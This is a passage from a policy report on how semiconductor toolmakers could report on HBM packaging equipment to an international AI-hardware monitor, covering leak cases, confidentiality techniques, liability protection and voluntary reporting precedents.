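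Engineer Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary, where he took charge of equipment sales. Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026) reports that he obtained classified information on TSMC's advanced chips from 2023 to 2025. Monica Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (2026) reports that the secrets concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

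A Taiwanese court found that he had used friendships with former colleagues to get the material, then photographed it, copied it and passed it on to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to TSMC. The judge thought he mainly wanted to do better at his job. On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison and four others to up to six years (WOKV, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, 2026). It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. The unit said in May that it would not appeal (Lee, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*, 2026).

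Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found the company itself to be involved. The fine is tiny for one of the world's largest toolmakers, but the prison terms are a much stronger warning to individuals. A sales engineer in Taiwan who has read about Chen Li-ming will want a clear legal instruction before sending anyone information about TSMC.

*TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat* (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025) reports that Tokyo Electron sees its customers' technology plans for the next ten years, and that its chief executive has said this helps it stay ahead of other toolmakers. A customer that resented a toolmaker's reports could keep buying its machines but stop sharing its own plans. The toolmaker's sales would hold up for several years while its next machines got worse, and a compensation scheme that counted only lost orders would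 not cover that loss.

The case is limited evidence about machine data, because Chen Li-ming got the secrets from former colleagues, and better controls on Tokyo Electron's service records would not have stopped him. The monitor would be exposed to the same kind of leak, since an analyst who had spent years reading reports on HBM plants would be a valuable recruit for a memory maker.

### How the Samsung case ended

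The older Korean case is closer to what a chipmaker would fear from a reporting scheme, because the alleged leaks started with service visits. In February 2010, prosecutors in Seoul indicted 18 people over leaks of Samsung's chip technology to its rival Hynix, now SK Hynix. They said Applied Materials' Korean unit had gained access to Samsung's "core technology" by installing and maintaining equipment there. The defendants included the unit's former head, who was by then a vice president of the American parent.

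The civil dispute ended first, when Applied and Samsung settled in late 2010. Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials announces agreement with Samsung Electronics* describes the terms. For three years, Applied would give Samsung rebates that grew with Samsung's purchases, along with credits for upgrades, engineering services and spare parts. Samsung gave up its potential claims over the alleged theft.

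In the criminal case, the court acquitted nine employees of Applied's Korean unit on 7 February 2013, including the former head, and found one guilty on some charges, according to Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* (2013). That employee received a suspended sentence. CDRinfo's *Samsung And SK Hynix Employees Found Guilty of Leaking Samsung's Technology* (2013) reports suspended sentences for one Samsung employee, two SK Hynix employees and a person it calls a subcontractor, who may be the same Applied employee. Prosecutors and several defendants appealed, and a ruling was expected in early 2014, so these verdicts may not have stood.

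Samsung kept buying from Applied Materials after Applied employees were accused of stealing from Samsung. It had provided about 10% of Applied's sales in the 2009 financial year, and Applied gives its share as 12% in 2011, 20% in 2012 and 13% in 2013. In 2012, while the trial was still running, Samsung bought about $1.7 billion of equipment and services from Applied.

The rise suggests that a chipmaker will tolerate a serious breach of trust if it needs the machines and the toolmaker pays for the damage. It doesn't show that Samsung had forgiven Applied, because the rebates rewarded Samsung for buying more and memory makers' spending swings a lot from year to year. Samsung could have replaced some of Applied's machines, but not all of them quickly. A customer of Hanmi or ASMPT has more alternatives and might be less patient.

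### Deciding what goes into a report

A toolmaker that starts from its files and asks what it could share will send too much or nothing. It is safer to start from the monitor's question, written out in full, and then test every field against it:

1. Would the monitor's answer change if the field were missing? If not, drop it.
2. Would a rougher value do, such as a range instead of a figure? If so, coarsen it.
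3. Would the answer be just as useful in three months? If so, delay it.
4. Would a total for several machines, plants or customers do? If so, aggregate it.
5. Could a rival combine what is left with public information to learn something it shouldn't? If so, go through the fields again.

Take two questions about the Chinese packaging plant to which Besi, in the earlier example, sold twelve bonders. The first is how many HBM stacks the plant could make in a year at most. The second is whether any of the bonders has moved. Together they might lead to a report like this:

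| Field | Treatment | What the monitor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including speed upgrades | Keep | Nothing |
| Serial number | Keep, for the monitor's staff only | Member states can't trace machines themselves |
| Address | Keep, but show member states only the country | Member states can't check the site themselves |
| Delivery date | Give the quarter, after installation | Some warning of a new plant |
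| Service visit | Give the month and whether the machine was there | Signs of a sudden rush of work |
| Parts orders | Drop | A rough idea of how hard the machine runs |
| Count of dies placed | Drop | Actual output |
| Settings and yields | Drop | Actual output and quality |

The two questions need different levels of detail. A total for China would be enough to put a ceiling on national output, but it would hide the two bonders that went to a building across town, because China would still have twelve. To find moved machines, a monitor has to see each machine's serial number and address.

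Aggregation also protects customers less than it seems to. South Korea has two makers of HBM, so if the monitor published a national total of bonders, Samsung could subtract its own machines and learn how many SK Hynix had. Statistical agencies have the same problem with small industries, and they withhold a total when too few firms contribute to it. The monitor could publish very little about HBM under that rule.

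### What twelve bonders give away

Besi has advertised speeds of up to about 2,000 dies an hour for one of its hybrid bonders, which join dies copper to copper. Bonders that use heat and pressure are generally slower. If a hybrid bonder ran at that advertised speed every hour of the year, it would place 17.5 million dies. Twelve of them would place 210 million, enough for 13.1 million stacks of sixteen dies each. At eight stacks per processor, that would supply about 1.6 million AI processors a year.

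To work this out, the monitor needs only the machines' model, number and address and the toolmaker's brochure.

The plant would make much less than this ceiling. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bonders run 80% of the time at half their top speed and 70% of the stacks work. The plant would then make enough memory for about 460,000 processors, and the ceiling would be 3.6 times too high. The ceiling would still be enough to show compliance if the agreement allowed the plant to make memory for two million processors. If the limit were one million, the ceiling would not show whether the plant was complying, and the monitor would need other evidence.

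Even then, process data may be a poor choice. A plant can slow its bonders down today and speed them up tomorrow, so a setting that an engineer reads on a visit is weak evidence of how the machines run between visits. If the concern is that a country could suddenly break out of the agreement's limits, what the machines could do matters most, and their rated speed is a reasonable guide to that. Reports should also include software upgrades that raise the rated speed, because selling one is in effect selling more bonders.

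The same calculation shows how much harm late reports and missing addresses could do. Each bonder could supply memory for up to 137,000 processors a year, or 34,000 in a quarter. If Besi's report on the two missing machines arrived three months late, an undeclared plant could have made memory for as many as 68,000 processors before the monitor started looking.

A rival could still learn about the plant from the remaining fields. The machine model shows how the plant has chosen to join dies, and an order for hybrid bonders suggests that a memory maker is about to change methods. A rival could also use the number of machines to estimate the plant's capacity, as the monitor does. A buyer could make the same estimate, and would push for a lower price if it knew its supplier had spare capacity.

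Some of this is already public. Hanmi has announced bonder orders from SK Hynix, including their value, in stock exchange filings, and SK Hynix has kept buying from it. Investors learn roughly how much equipment SK Hynix has bought, but not where each machine is. A chipmaker that tolerates such announcements could probably accept a confidential report of model and number. The address will be harder to agree on, particularly for plants the owner has not announced.

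### Ways to check without handing over the file

A toolmaker could give its full records to an independent body that answers the monitor's questions without passing on the records. The body might confirm that a plant has no more bonders than it declared, and hand over a serial number only if something is wrong. Toolmakers already trust a similar arrangement with their sales figures, which they send to the trade associations SEMI and SEAJ. The associations publish totals by region and product without naming customers.

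The body would have to keep much more revealing records than those, and both Washington and Beijing would have to trust it. It would be an obvious target for hackers and recruiters. Its host country should also give it immunity from searches and court orders. Otherwise, a rival government could subpoena what the toolmakers had refused to send. A simpler version leaves the records where they are. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement of 1972, a state can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to read especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking a copy.

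Under managed access, inspectors visit the plant but the owner controls what they see. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computer displays, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way. In a packaging plant, the owner could cover the bonders' screens and leave the serial plates visible. An inspector could then count twelve machines in an afternoon without learning their settings.

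Managed access is the only one of these methods that lets inspectors check the machines themselves. It can't help with buildings they don't know about, so they would still want sales records to work out how many machines to look for. Like any inspection, it also needs the host country's consent.

Cryptography would let Besi commit to a record without revealing it. Besi would add a long random number to each machine's record and put both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It would send the monitor only the fingerprints. If the monitor later questioned one machine, Besi would reveal that record and its random number, and the monitor would recompute the fingerprint to check that nothing had changed. Serial numbers and addresses are easy to guess, so without the random number the monitor could try every plausible combination until one matched the fingerprint.

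Toolmakers could also work out how many machines they have in total without telling one another their own counts. Suppose Besi has 12 bonders in a country, Hanmi has 20 and ASMPT has 8. Each firm splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Besi might split 12 into 50, −61 and 23. Each firm then adds the three parts it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums might be 45, 9 and −14, which add up to the correct total of 40, and no firm has seen another's number. However, if two of the firms shared their numbers with each other, they could work out the third's.

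Danish sugar beet farmers used a more elaborate version of this method in 2008. They were trading the right to grow beets for the country's only sugar producer and did not want that company to learn from their bids how profitable they were. A memory maker has a similar worry about its largest buyer.

These techniques prove that a number has not changed or that a sum is right, but not that Besi listed every bonder or that a bonder is where Besi's records place it. They would work best alongside inspections. The toolmaker commits to its list before the inspectors choose a plant, then reveals only the records for that plant. The customer's other sites stay hidden, and the toolmaker can't adjust the list once it knows where the inspectors are going.

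For a country that has joined the agreement, this combination looks better than sending every address to the monitor at the start. Its weakness is that nobody would know to ask for an undeclared plant's records. To deal with that, the monitor could ask toolmakers each quarter to answer yes or no to whether they have delivered or serviced any machine at an address outside the country's declared list. A toolmaker that answered "yes" would have to reveal that one record. Besi would have had to answer "yes" for the building across town as soon as its head office learned of it.

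### Why chemical makers helped and drug makers resisted

The chemical and drug industries have faced similar requests. American chemical companies spent years helping to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators, took part in trial inspections and urged the US Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 ban on germ weapons. The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, citing risks to business secrets among its reasons, and the negotiations collapsed.

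The chemical companies got confidentiality rules that were acceptable to them. The convention's annex on confidential information allows the inspectorate to request only what it needs. Inspectorate staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A monitor of AI hardware would need rules at least that strict, since a memory maker might offer one of its analysts a job. For the least dangerous group of listed chemicals, companies declare output in ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Governments have used this method, the second step of the procedure above, since 1997.

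Chemical makers also had a financial reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The association warned that American firms could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. Drug makers faced no comparable loss if the biological protocol failed, so for them the visits had only drawbacks.

The two industries also had different secrets to protect. A chemical inspector can learn a lot from tonnages and from checking for a few listed substances. A biotechnology company's most valuable work may be in a living culture, and a visitor who left with a tiny sample could take years of research. PhRMA's members also doubted that visits would catch anyone, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons and a cheat can clean them before the inspectors arrive. They worried that a mistaken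 suspicion would damage a company's reputation.

Drug makers had an interest in making the visits sound both dangerous and useless. The US government also helped defeat the protocol, because it wanted to protect its own biodefence work and thought the draft would not catch cheats. But the drug makers' objections were consistent with what they stood to lose, as was the chemical makers' support.

For a basic report, packaging tools resemble chemicals. Bonders are large and countable, they have serial numbers, and a monitor can learn a good deal from them without seeing any settings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict equipment sales to countries outside it, which would give toolmakers a reason to want their main markets to join. Once a report includes process data, drug makers are the better comparison, because a page of settings can reveal years of work just as a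 sample can. A monitor that insisted on settings and yields should expect the kind of resistance drug makers put up.

The chemical precedent has a large gap because chemical companies declared their own production, so the firms that negotiated the confidentiality rules had their own secrets to protect. A toolmaker would be reporting on its customers. Besi and Hanmi might accept a reporting field that SK Hynix would fight, or reject one covering information that SK Hynix had already announced to investors. Chipmakers therefore need to take part when governments choose the fields, including CXMT if China is to join.

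Trial reports would be a cheap way to start. A toolmaker and a willing customer could fill in a draft form for one plant, then ask an outside engineer how much it reveals about the customer's process. If the engineer could estimate the plant's yield, the form would contain too much detail.

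## Protecting toolmakers from liability for mistaken reports

A report that omits settings and yields is less harmful to customers, but its remaining fields can still be wrong. In the earlier example, Besi sold twelve bonders to a packaging plant in China, and its engineer saw only ten. Suppose the other two were in a locked storeroom waiting for parts, and Besi told the monitor they were missing. If the Dutch government then delayed the plant's next delivery, the plant would lose production because of Besi's mistake and would want compensation.

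### Who could punish the toolmaker

A report can go wrong in four main ways, and different people could act against Besi in each case:

| Error | In the example | Who could act against Besi |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Besi reports two missing bonders that are in the storeroom | The customer, for lost business or a damaged reputation; Chinese authorities |
| Missed violation | The bonders are in an undeclared plant and Besi reports nothing | The Dutch government; the US government, if its export rules cover the machines |
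| Late or incomplete report | Besi reports after five months, or leaves out an address it knows | The Dutch government, with a heavier penalty if the delay was deliberate |
| Leak | A rival memory maker obtains the report | The customer, for breach of confidence; prosecutors, if it contains trade secrets |

Legal protection has to cover accurate reports as well as mistaken ones, because an accurate report can also lead to a lawsuit. Truth is usually a defence to defamation, but not to a claim that Besi broke a confidentiality agreement.

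A report can also go out of date. US export rules treat a company's statements to BIS as continuing in effect, so the company has to tell BIS when it learns that an important fact has changed. If Besi gave BIS a machine's correct address in January, heard in June that the machine had moved, and didn't tell BIS, it could be violating the rules.

A toolmaker will report too little if it mainly fears its customers and too much if it mainly fears its government.

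### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose toolmakers handle 2,000 packaging-tool transactions a year, including sales, resales and large parts orders, and two of these transactions hide a violation. If the toolmakers use a screening test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest transactions, it will flag an average of 1.8 violations and about 20 honest transactions a year. About 20 of the 22 flags will be wrong.

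The test is fairly accurate, but honest transactions outnumber violations by about a thousand to one. If a single flag were enough to stop deliveries, about eleven of every twelve customers cut off would be innocent.

A second check helps a lot. The toolmaker could compare the flagged transaction with its service records, or ask the engineer to look in the storeroom. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 10% of the honest transactions. The table compares it with the screening test alone and with a nervous toolmaker that flags anything slightly odd:

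| Method | Real violations flagged | Honest transactions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Screening test, then second check | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| Nervous toolmaker (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 2.0 | 200 | 1% |

The nervous toolmaker flags slightly more real violations. But if the monitor has staff to investigate only 22 flags a year, it can check about a ninth of the 202 it receives. If it picks them at random, it will find one violation every four or five years, compared with nearly two a year from the ordinary test.

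All these figures are invented, and the result depends most on the number of real violations. If 20 of the 2,000 transactions involved a violation, nearly half of the ordinary test's flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true rate of violations for packaging tools, so a monitor should measure how many flags are correct before it lets any government act on one.

### The incentive not to look

Toolmakers can avoid some legal risk by knowing less about their machines. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a firm ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids the facts. Under BIS's guidance, a firm that has seen no warning signs doesn't have to look for them, but it may not block information that would normally reach it.

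Suppose a monitor asks a toolmaker to record when each machine goes offline. One bonder stays offline for three months, and nobody at head office follows up. Before the monitoring began, the toolmaker would never have noticed. Now it has a record that investigators can use to argue that it ignored a warning sign. The more data it collects, the more such records it will have, and it can't read them all carefully.

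The export rules also forbid a toolmaker to service a covered machine that it knows was exported or transferred illegally, unless BIS gives permission. An engineer who finds that a bonder was diverted may have to stop repairing it, and the toolmaker would then lose both the income and its best way of watching the machine. This discourages engineers from asking where a bonder came from, because they can keep working on it if they never ask.

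To correct this, a government could promise not to use data collected for the monitor as evidence of the toolmaker's knowledge, provided the toolmaker reports the warning sign within a fixed period, such as 30 days after the data arrives. BIS could also give toolmakers standing permission to keep servicing machines they have reported, unless it orders them to stop. The promise should cover only what the toolmaker learned through the scheme. Otherwise a firm that had knowingly helped a customer divert machines could protect itself by sending the evidence to the monitor.

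### The dispute over an ASML machine in China

In 2026 ASML, a toolmaker with unusually good records, failed to persuade the US government that those records were right. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that one of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines might be in China. Only EUV machines can print the finest circuit patterns, and ASML has never had permission to sell them there.

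After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". In it, ASML counted 314 machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*. ASML said that it could automatically detect when a machine lost its connection or behaved abnormally, and that customers could not move one without ASML's help. The machines weigh 180 tons, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026), so they would be hard to move in secret.

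Several US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that they said they had evidence ASML had shipped special transport equipment and other EUV components to Chinese customers. They would not provide documents and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. ASML denied shipping any EUV-specific equipment to China.

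In July ASML was still asking for the evidence. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", and that the Dutch government was not investigating it. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that ASML had shipped a whole machine to China, but some believed components might have arrived through its suppliers or other third parties. In late November, Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* still described only an American concern and ASML's denial. The United States has published no evidence, and the claim remains unproven.

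The two sides were partly arguing about different things. ASML's location records are strong evidence about whole machines but provide little evidence about components that a supplier might have sold. Even perfect records of 340 machines could not disprove the officials' claim about transport equipment.

When a government accuses a toolmaker, the toolmaker's records are a reasonable starting point, because nobody else has a complete list of its machines. But the government won't accept those records as proof, and the toolmaker can't disprove a claim that names no machine, shipment or site. The government should therefore have to give the monitor at least one of these details, in confidence if necessary. The monitor could then check it without revealing the source to the toolmaker.

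Random inspections would be a poor substitute for that detail. If one of the 340 machines were missing, a monitor that visited 34 at random would have only a 10% chance of picking it. The monitor would do better to start with the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send ASML any data.

Besi or Hanmi would have a much weaker defence than ASML. A die bonder is far smaller than an EUV machine, an owner can move it without the maker's help, and a plant may not connect it to outside networks. If Lutnick had asked Besi whether one of its bonders was in an undeclared Chinese plant, Besi could often have told him only where it had delivered the machine.

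ASML's phrase "no indication" is a useful model for anyone drafting a report because it describes what the company has found. It would stay true even if an EUV machine later turned up in China, whereas a certificate that no machine was there would be proved false. On reporting forms, toolmakers should state what their records show and should not have to guarantee facts they can't check.

### How American law protects banks that report

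American banks have had legal protection for their reports of suspicious transactions since 1992. Under section 5318(g)(3) of title 31 of the US Code, a bank that reports a possible violation is not liable to anyone under federal law, state law or a contract, either for the report or for not telling the customer about it. The protection covers both compulsory and voluntary reports, and extends to the bank's directors, employees and agents.

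The reference to contracts would matter most to toolmakers, because a confidentiality agreement usually requires them to warn the customer before they disclose anything. A similar law protects couriers, credit card issuers and domain name registrars that volunteer material to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That law doesn't mention contracts, according to the text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 57b2b*, so the effect of a confidentiality clause could be more open to dispute.

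Banks also may not tell the customer about a report. The ban covers former staff and contractors, and officials who know about the report may reveal it only as far as their duties require. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, tells money-transfer firms in its guidance *Disclosure Prohibited* to refuse most subpoenas for a report and to notify the agency.

In 2021 Congress authorised a trial in which banks could share these reports with their foreign branches, but it generally excluded branches in China and Russia. A toolmaker should be just as careful about sharing its reports with its Chinese subsidiary, where officials could copy them and staff could face pressure to reveal them.

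Toolmakers should copy only part of this secrecy. A warning would give a dishonest plant time to bring two bonders back from across town before an inspection. But an honest plant that knew about a report could clear up most false alarms with a phone call. Customers should therefore see the routine reports about their machines, so they can correct a wrong serial number or address. A toolmaker that suspects diversion should tell the monitor first and let it decide when to ask the customer.

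American laws also differ on how careful the reporter has to be. The bank statute doesn't mention good faith, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether banks need it. In 1997 one court held that a bank needed a good-faith suspicion to claim the protection. In 2003 another court protected Banco Popular without that condition. The bank's report had led to a customer's arrest, and prosecutors had dropped the case. Counsel Stack's *12 U.S.C. § 2219e* shows that the law for farm lenders does require good faith. The Federal Trade Commission law requires a reasonable belief that the material is relevant.

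A law without a good-faith condition gives the toolmaker more certainty, because a customer can't force it into a long trial about its motives. It is also easier to abuse. A bonder maker could report a customer that was about to buy from Hanmi, hoping an investigation would delay the order. A sensible compromise is to presume good faith and make the customer prove that the toolmaker knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true.

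### Why protected firms report too much

A bank protected from lawsuits risks little by filing a report, but it can face a large fine for missing a case of money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 article how these incentives can make the reporting system less informative. In his model, banks see how suspicious each transaction is, while the government sees only which ones they report. As the fine for a missed case rises, banks start reporting transactions that are less suspicious. If they report everything, the government learns no more than if they had reported nothing.

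A toolmaker would face the same calculation. It saves money by reporting a transaction whenever

chance of a violation × chance of discovery × fine > cost of the report

Suppose a report costs $1,000 in staff time, the fine is $30 million, and the government would discover half of all unreported violations. The toolmaker then gains by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of involving a violation. In the earlier example, even the transactions that passed the screening test have about a 1 in 9,900 chance, because the test misses 10% of violations. The toolmaker would therefore report all 2,000 transactions, which would not narrow the monitor's search at all.

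Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $10,000 would raise the threshold to about 1 in 1,400, and the toolmaker would go back to reporting only the 22 flags. But a fee would also discourage toolmakers from reporting weak but genuine suspicions. The fee should not apply to routine reports, since every toolmaker would have to file them and a government may be reimbursing the cost of filing.

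Takáts found American bank data consistent with his model, but the data don't prove it, because much else about US enforcement changed after the attacks of September 2001. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study of 19 large banks, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the industry, found that at the median bank only about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank.

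The better solution for toolmakers is to punish fewer honest misses. Besi should face no fine if it ran the required checks and missed a diversion, but a large one if it ignored a problem in its own records. The monitor should also tell each toolmaker which of its reports were right, so that the company can improve its test. US law already requires FinCEN to publish, at least twice a year, patterns it sees in banks' reports, and a monitor could do the same for diverted machines.

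### Credit for coming forward

BIS gives lower penalties to firms that disclose their own violations. Under the guidelines it revised in 2024, the starting penalty in a serious case is up to half the legal maximum if the firm came forward, and up to the full maximum if it didn't. For shipments like those that led Applied Materials to pay $252.5 million, coming forward could have saved a firm about $126 million.

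BIS also encourages firms to report one another. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, wrote in 2023 that a firm whose tip led to a case against someone else could receive credit if it later broke the rules itself. He added that if a firm deliberately hid a significant violation of its own, BIS would treat that as a reason for a higher penalty. The credit for tips would help a toolmaker that expects to make occasional mistakes, but BIS decides how much to give.

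A toolmaker that reports a mistake to an international monitor could lose credit with BIS for disclosing it voluntarily. BIS gives full credit only if the disclosure arrives before the US government has learned much the same thing from another source and started investigating. If Lam Research told the monitor in March that it had shipped a part to the wrong plant, and the monitor told Washington in April, Lam's own disclosure to BIS in May might come too late. US law should treat a report to the monitor as a disclosure made to BIS on the same day.

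BIS's procedure is also a good model for urgent reports. A firm can send a short first notice and then has 180 days to investigate and send a full account. Toolmakers could report at once that two bonders seem to be missing and explain later what happened to them.

### Who pays when the monitor makes the mistake

A monitor can lose or misread a toolmaker's accurate report. International inspectors usually have immunity from lawsuits, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate is not liable for confidentiality breaches by its staff. A chipmaker that couldn't sue the monitor would look for someone else to sue, most likely the toolmaker.

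The United States dealt with this problem in its 1998 law implementing the convention. A company can sue the US government over claims that international inspectors or American officials took its property without compensation or committed a civil wrong, such as unlawfully disclosing its trade secrets. The government can't use sovereign immunity to block these claims, and the law makes it American policy to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

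A law for toolmakers should let their customers make similar claims. If a leak from the monitor revealed where SK Hynix was installing bonders, SK Hynix could claim against a government and would have less reason to blame Hanmi. The law should also cover false alarms. In the storeroom example, the Dutch government decided to delay the delivery, so it should compensate the plant if it acted before anyone had checked.

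The law can also make leaks less likely. American aviation law forbids the Federal Aviation Administration, and any agency it shares information with, from disclosing safety information that companies volunteered. CustomsMobile's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* shows that this protection depends partly on the head of the agency finding that disclosure would discourage companies from providing more. A rule for toolmakers should not require such a finding, because a customer deciding whether to let in an engineer needs to know beforehand that any report will stay confidential. The rule should also bind every government that receives information from the monitor.

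### A workable rule

A national law that put these protections together could have five parts:

1. The toolmaker reports listed facts and how it knows them, and does not have to say whether anyone broke the agreement.
2. Nobody may sue or punish the toolmaker, its staff or its contractors for reporting in good faith to the monitor, or for not telling the customer, whatever their contracts say.
3. The toolmaker must correct a mistake within 30 days of learning of it and faces no penalty if it does. The monitor sends the correction to everyone who received the original report.
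4. If a court anywhere still orders the toolmaker or one of its employees to pay over a protected report, the toolmaker's government covers the award and the legal costs.
5. None of this protects anyone who knowingly files a false report or leaves out a fact to mislead the monitor, and none of it excuses the toolmaker's own violations.

The first part would prevent many false alarms. If the other two bonders are in the storeroom, "Our engineer saw ten bonders on 14 May, and we delivered twelve" is still true, but "The plant has diverted two bonders" is false. The monitor can also interpret the count better than Besi can, because it can compare Besi's report with those of other toolmakers.

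The deadline in the third part starts when the toolmaker learns of the mistake, so some firms might avoid finding out. The monitor should therefore send each toolmaker a yearly list of its machines to check against its own records.

Covering foreign awards could be the most expensive part, though the cost depends heavily on how many false alarms reach the monitor. Suppose one in twenty led to a lawsuit that cost $14 million, roughly the size of the sanctions settlement in Nanjing. Twenty false alarms a year would cost governments about $14 million a year. If a second check before filing cut that to two false alarms, the cost would fall to about $1.4 million. A government could make this check a condition of cover. It should also control the legal defence, because a toolmaker spending public money might settle too generously to keep a customer happy.

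### Where the protection stops

A country's law protects a toolmaker mainly in that country's courts. The bank statute rules out liability under American federal and state law, and it expressly leaves governments free to bring cases. A Chinese or South Korean judge could ignore a similar American or Dutch law for toolmakers. Customers would sue wherever the protection doesn't apply, and Besi has a factory in China that a court there could seize.

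A toolmaker's home country can limit the damage by refusing to enforce such judgments. The United States did this for authors and publishers in 2010 by barring its courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech. A similar Dutch law would protect Besi's head office and bank accounts in the Netherlands, but not its factory in China or its assets in other countries that recognise Chinese judgments.

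Many sale contracts also send disputes to private arbitrators instead of a court. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, but a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. The Dutch and Korean governments could state in law that an award against a toolmaker for a protected report conflicts with public policy. New sale contracts could rule out claims over reports to the monitor.

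An agreement that required every member to give the same protection in its courts would be much stronger, because a customer in a member country could no longer win such a case at home. Taiwan would be hard to include because China treats it as part of its territory and would probably block it from signing. TSMC could therefore still sue a toolmaker in a Taiwanese court unless Taiwan passed a matching law.

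Reimbursement is also worth much less to an engineer than to a company. The Dutch government could repay Besi for damages a court in Nanjing ordered it to pay, but it couldn't get the engineer who counted the bonders out of a Chinese prison.

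## Choosing between voluntary reporting and a legal duty

Legal protection makes reporting safer for a toolmaker but doesn't give it a reason to report. A government could leave the choice to the toolmaker, ask for reports while threatening to require them, or require them by law. Nuclear suppliers have sometimes volunteered information, and the US government has used both threats and legal duties to get data from chip companies.

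### What nuclear suppliers volunteered

In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began asking for information about suspicious attempts to buy nuclear-related equipment. Libya's secret weapons programme had come to light in late 2003, along with the international network of dealers that supplied it. According to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), the agency reasoned that a government wanting to build a secret nuclear plant has to buy sensitive parts on the open market, so it leaves traces, including enquiries that suppliers turn down.

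By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 states, and several were giving it details of refused exports and of enquiries that their companies had received but not filled. The agency promised strict confidentiality. Its staff had also proposed that its board ask every member state to provide such information voluntarily, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any recommendation.

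Tarvainen counts states, not companies, and other evidence suggests that few companies took part. Hund and Seward (2008) interviewed American suppliers for *Broadening Industry Governance to Include Nonproliferation* and found none that shared suspicious enquiries with the IAEA or even with their own regulator, though they interviewed only some of the industry. Hobbs and Young (2015), in *Calling All Actors*, still found that few firms did more than the law required.

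Project Alpha, a British scheme, had a wider reach, working with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in its first two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*. That figure includes discussions and training, so it overstates how many firms handed over enquiries. The project's staff expected some firms to withhold enquiries for fear of prosecution, even over orders they had refused. They suggested that a neutral body collect the enquiries and remove the reporting firm's name before passing them on.

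### Why Leybold changed its policy

The best-known volunteer was Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces. In the 1970s and 1980s its equipment went to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa. Inspectors later linked two of its welding machines to Iraq's secret uranium-enrichment project. Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecution.

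Leybold installed new management in October 1990 with orders to change its export practices. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that by then the press had criticised the company for years and it had lost business in Japan and the United States. An American criminal investigation and stricter German law added to the pressure after the 1991 Gulf War. The law required each exporter to name a senior executive who would be personally accountable for violations, and Leybold named its chief executive.

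In March 1992 Leybold announced that it would put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above its commercial interests. *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) describes a form with 26 questions for staff to answer about a buyer. One asked whether the customer kept Leybold's employees out of other parts of its plant. A bonder maker's engineers could easily answer the same question about their own customers. Leybold later began forwarding suspicious enquiries to the German authorities and the IAEA, after checking that the IAEA could keep them secret.

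The policy cost Leybold about €25 million in refused component sales between 1993 and 2003, according to its head of trade control, who thought the benefits were greater. Rivals filled most of the orders Leybold refused, and he told Hund and Seward that there is "almost always one who will supply."

However, Leybold was reporting would-be buyers it had already decided not to serve, so it lost almost nothing more by telling the IAEA. A toolmaker would be reporting customers it hoped to keep. Leybold's example is therefore weak evidence that Besi or Hanmi would volunteer. It is better evidence of what motivates a company's management, which in Leybold's case was losing respectable customers after a scandal.

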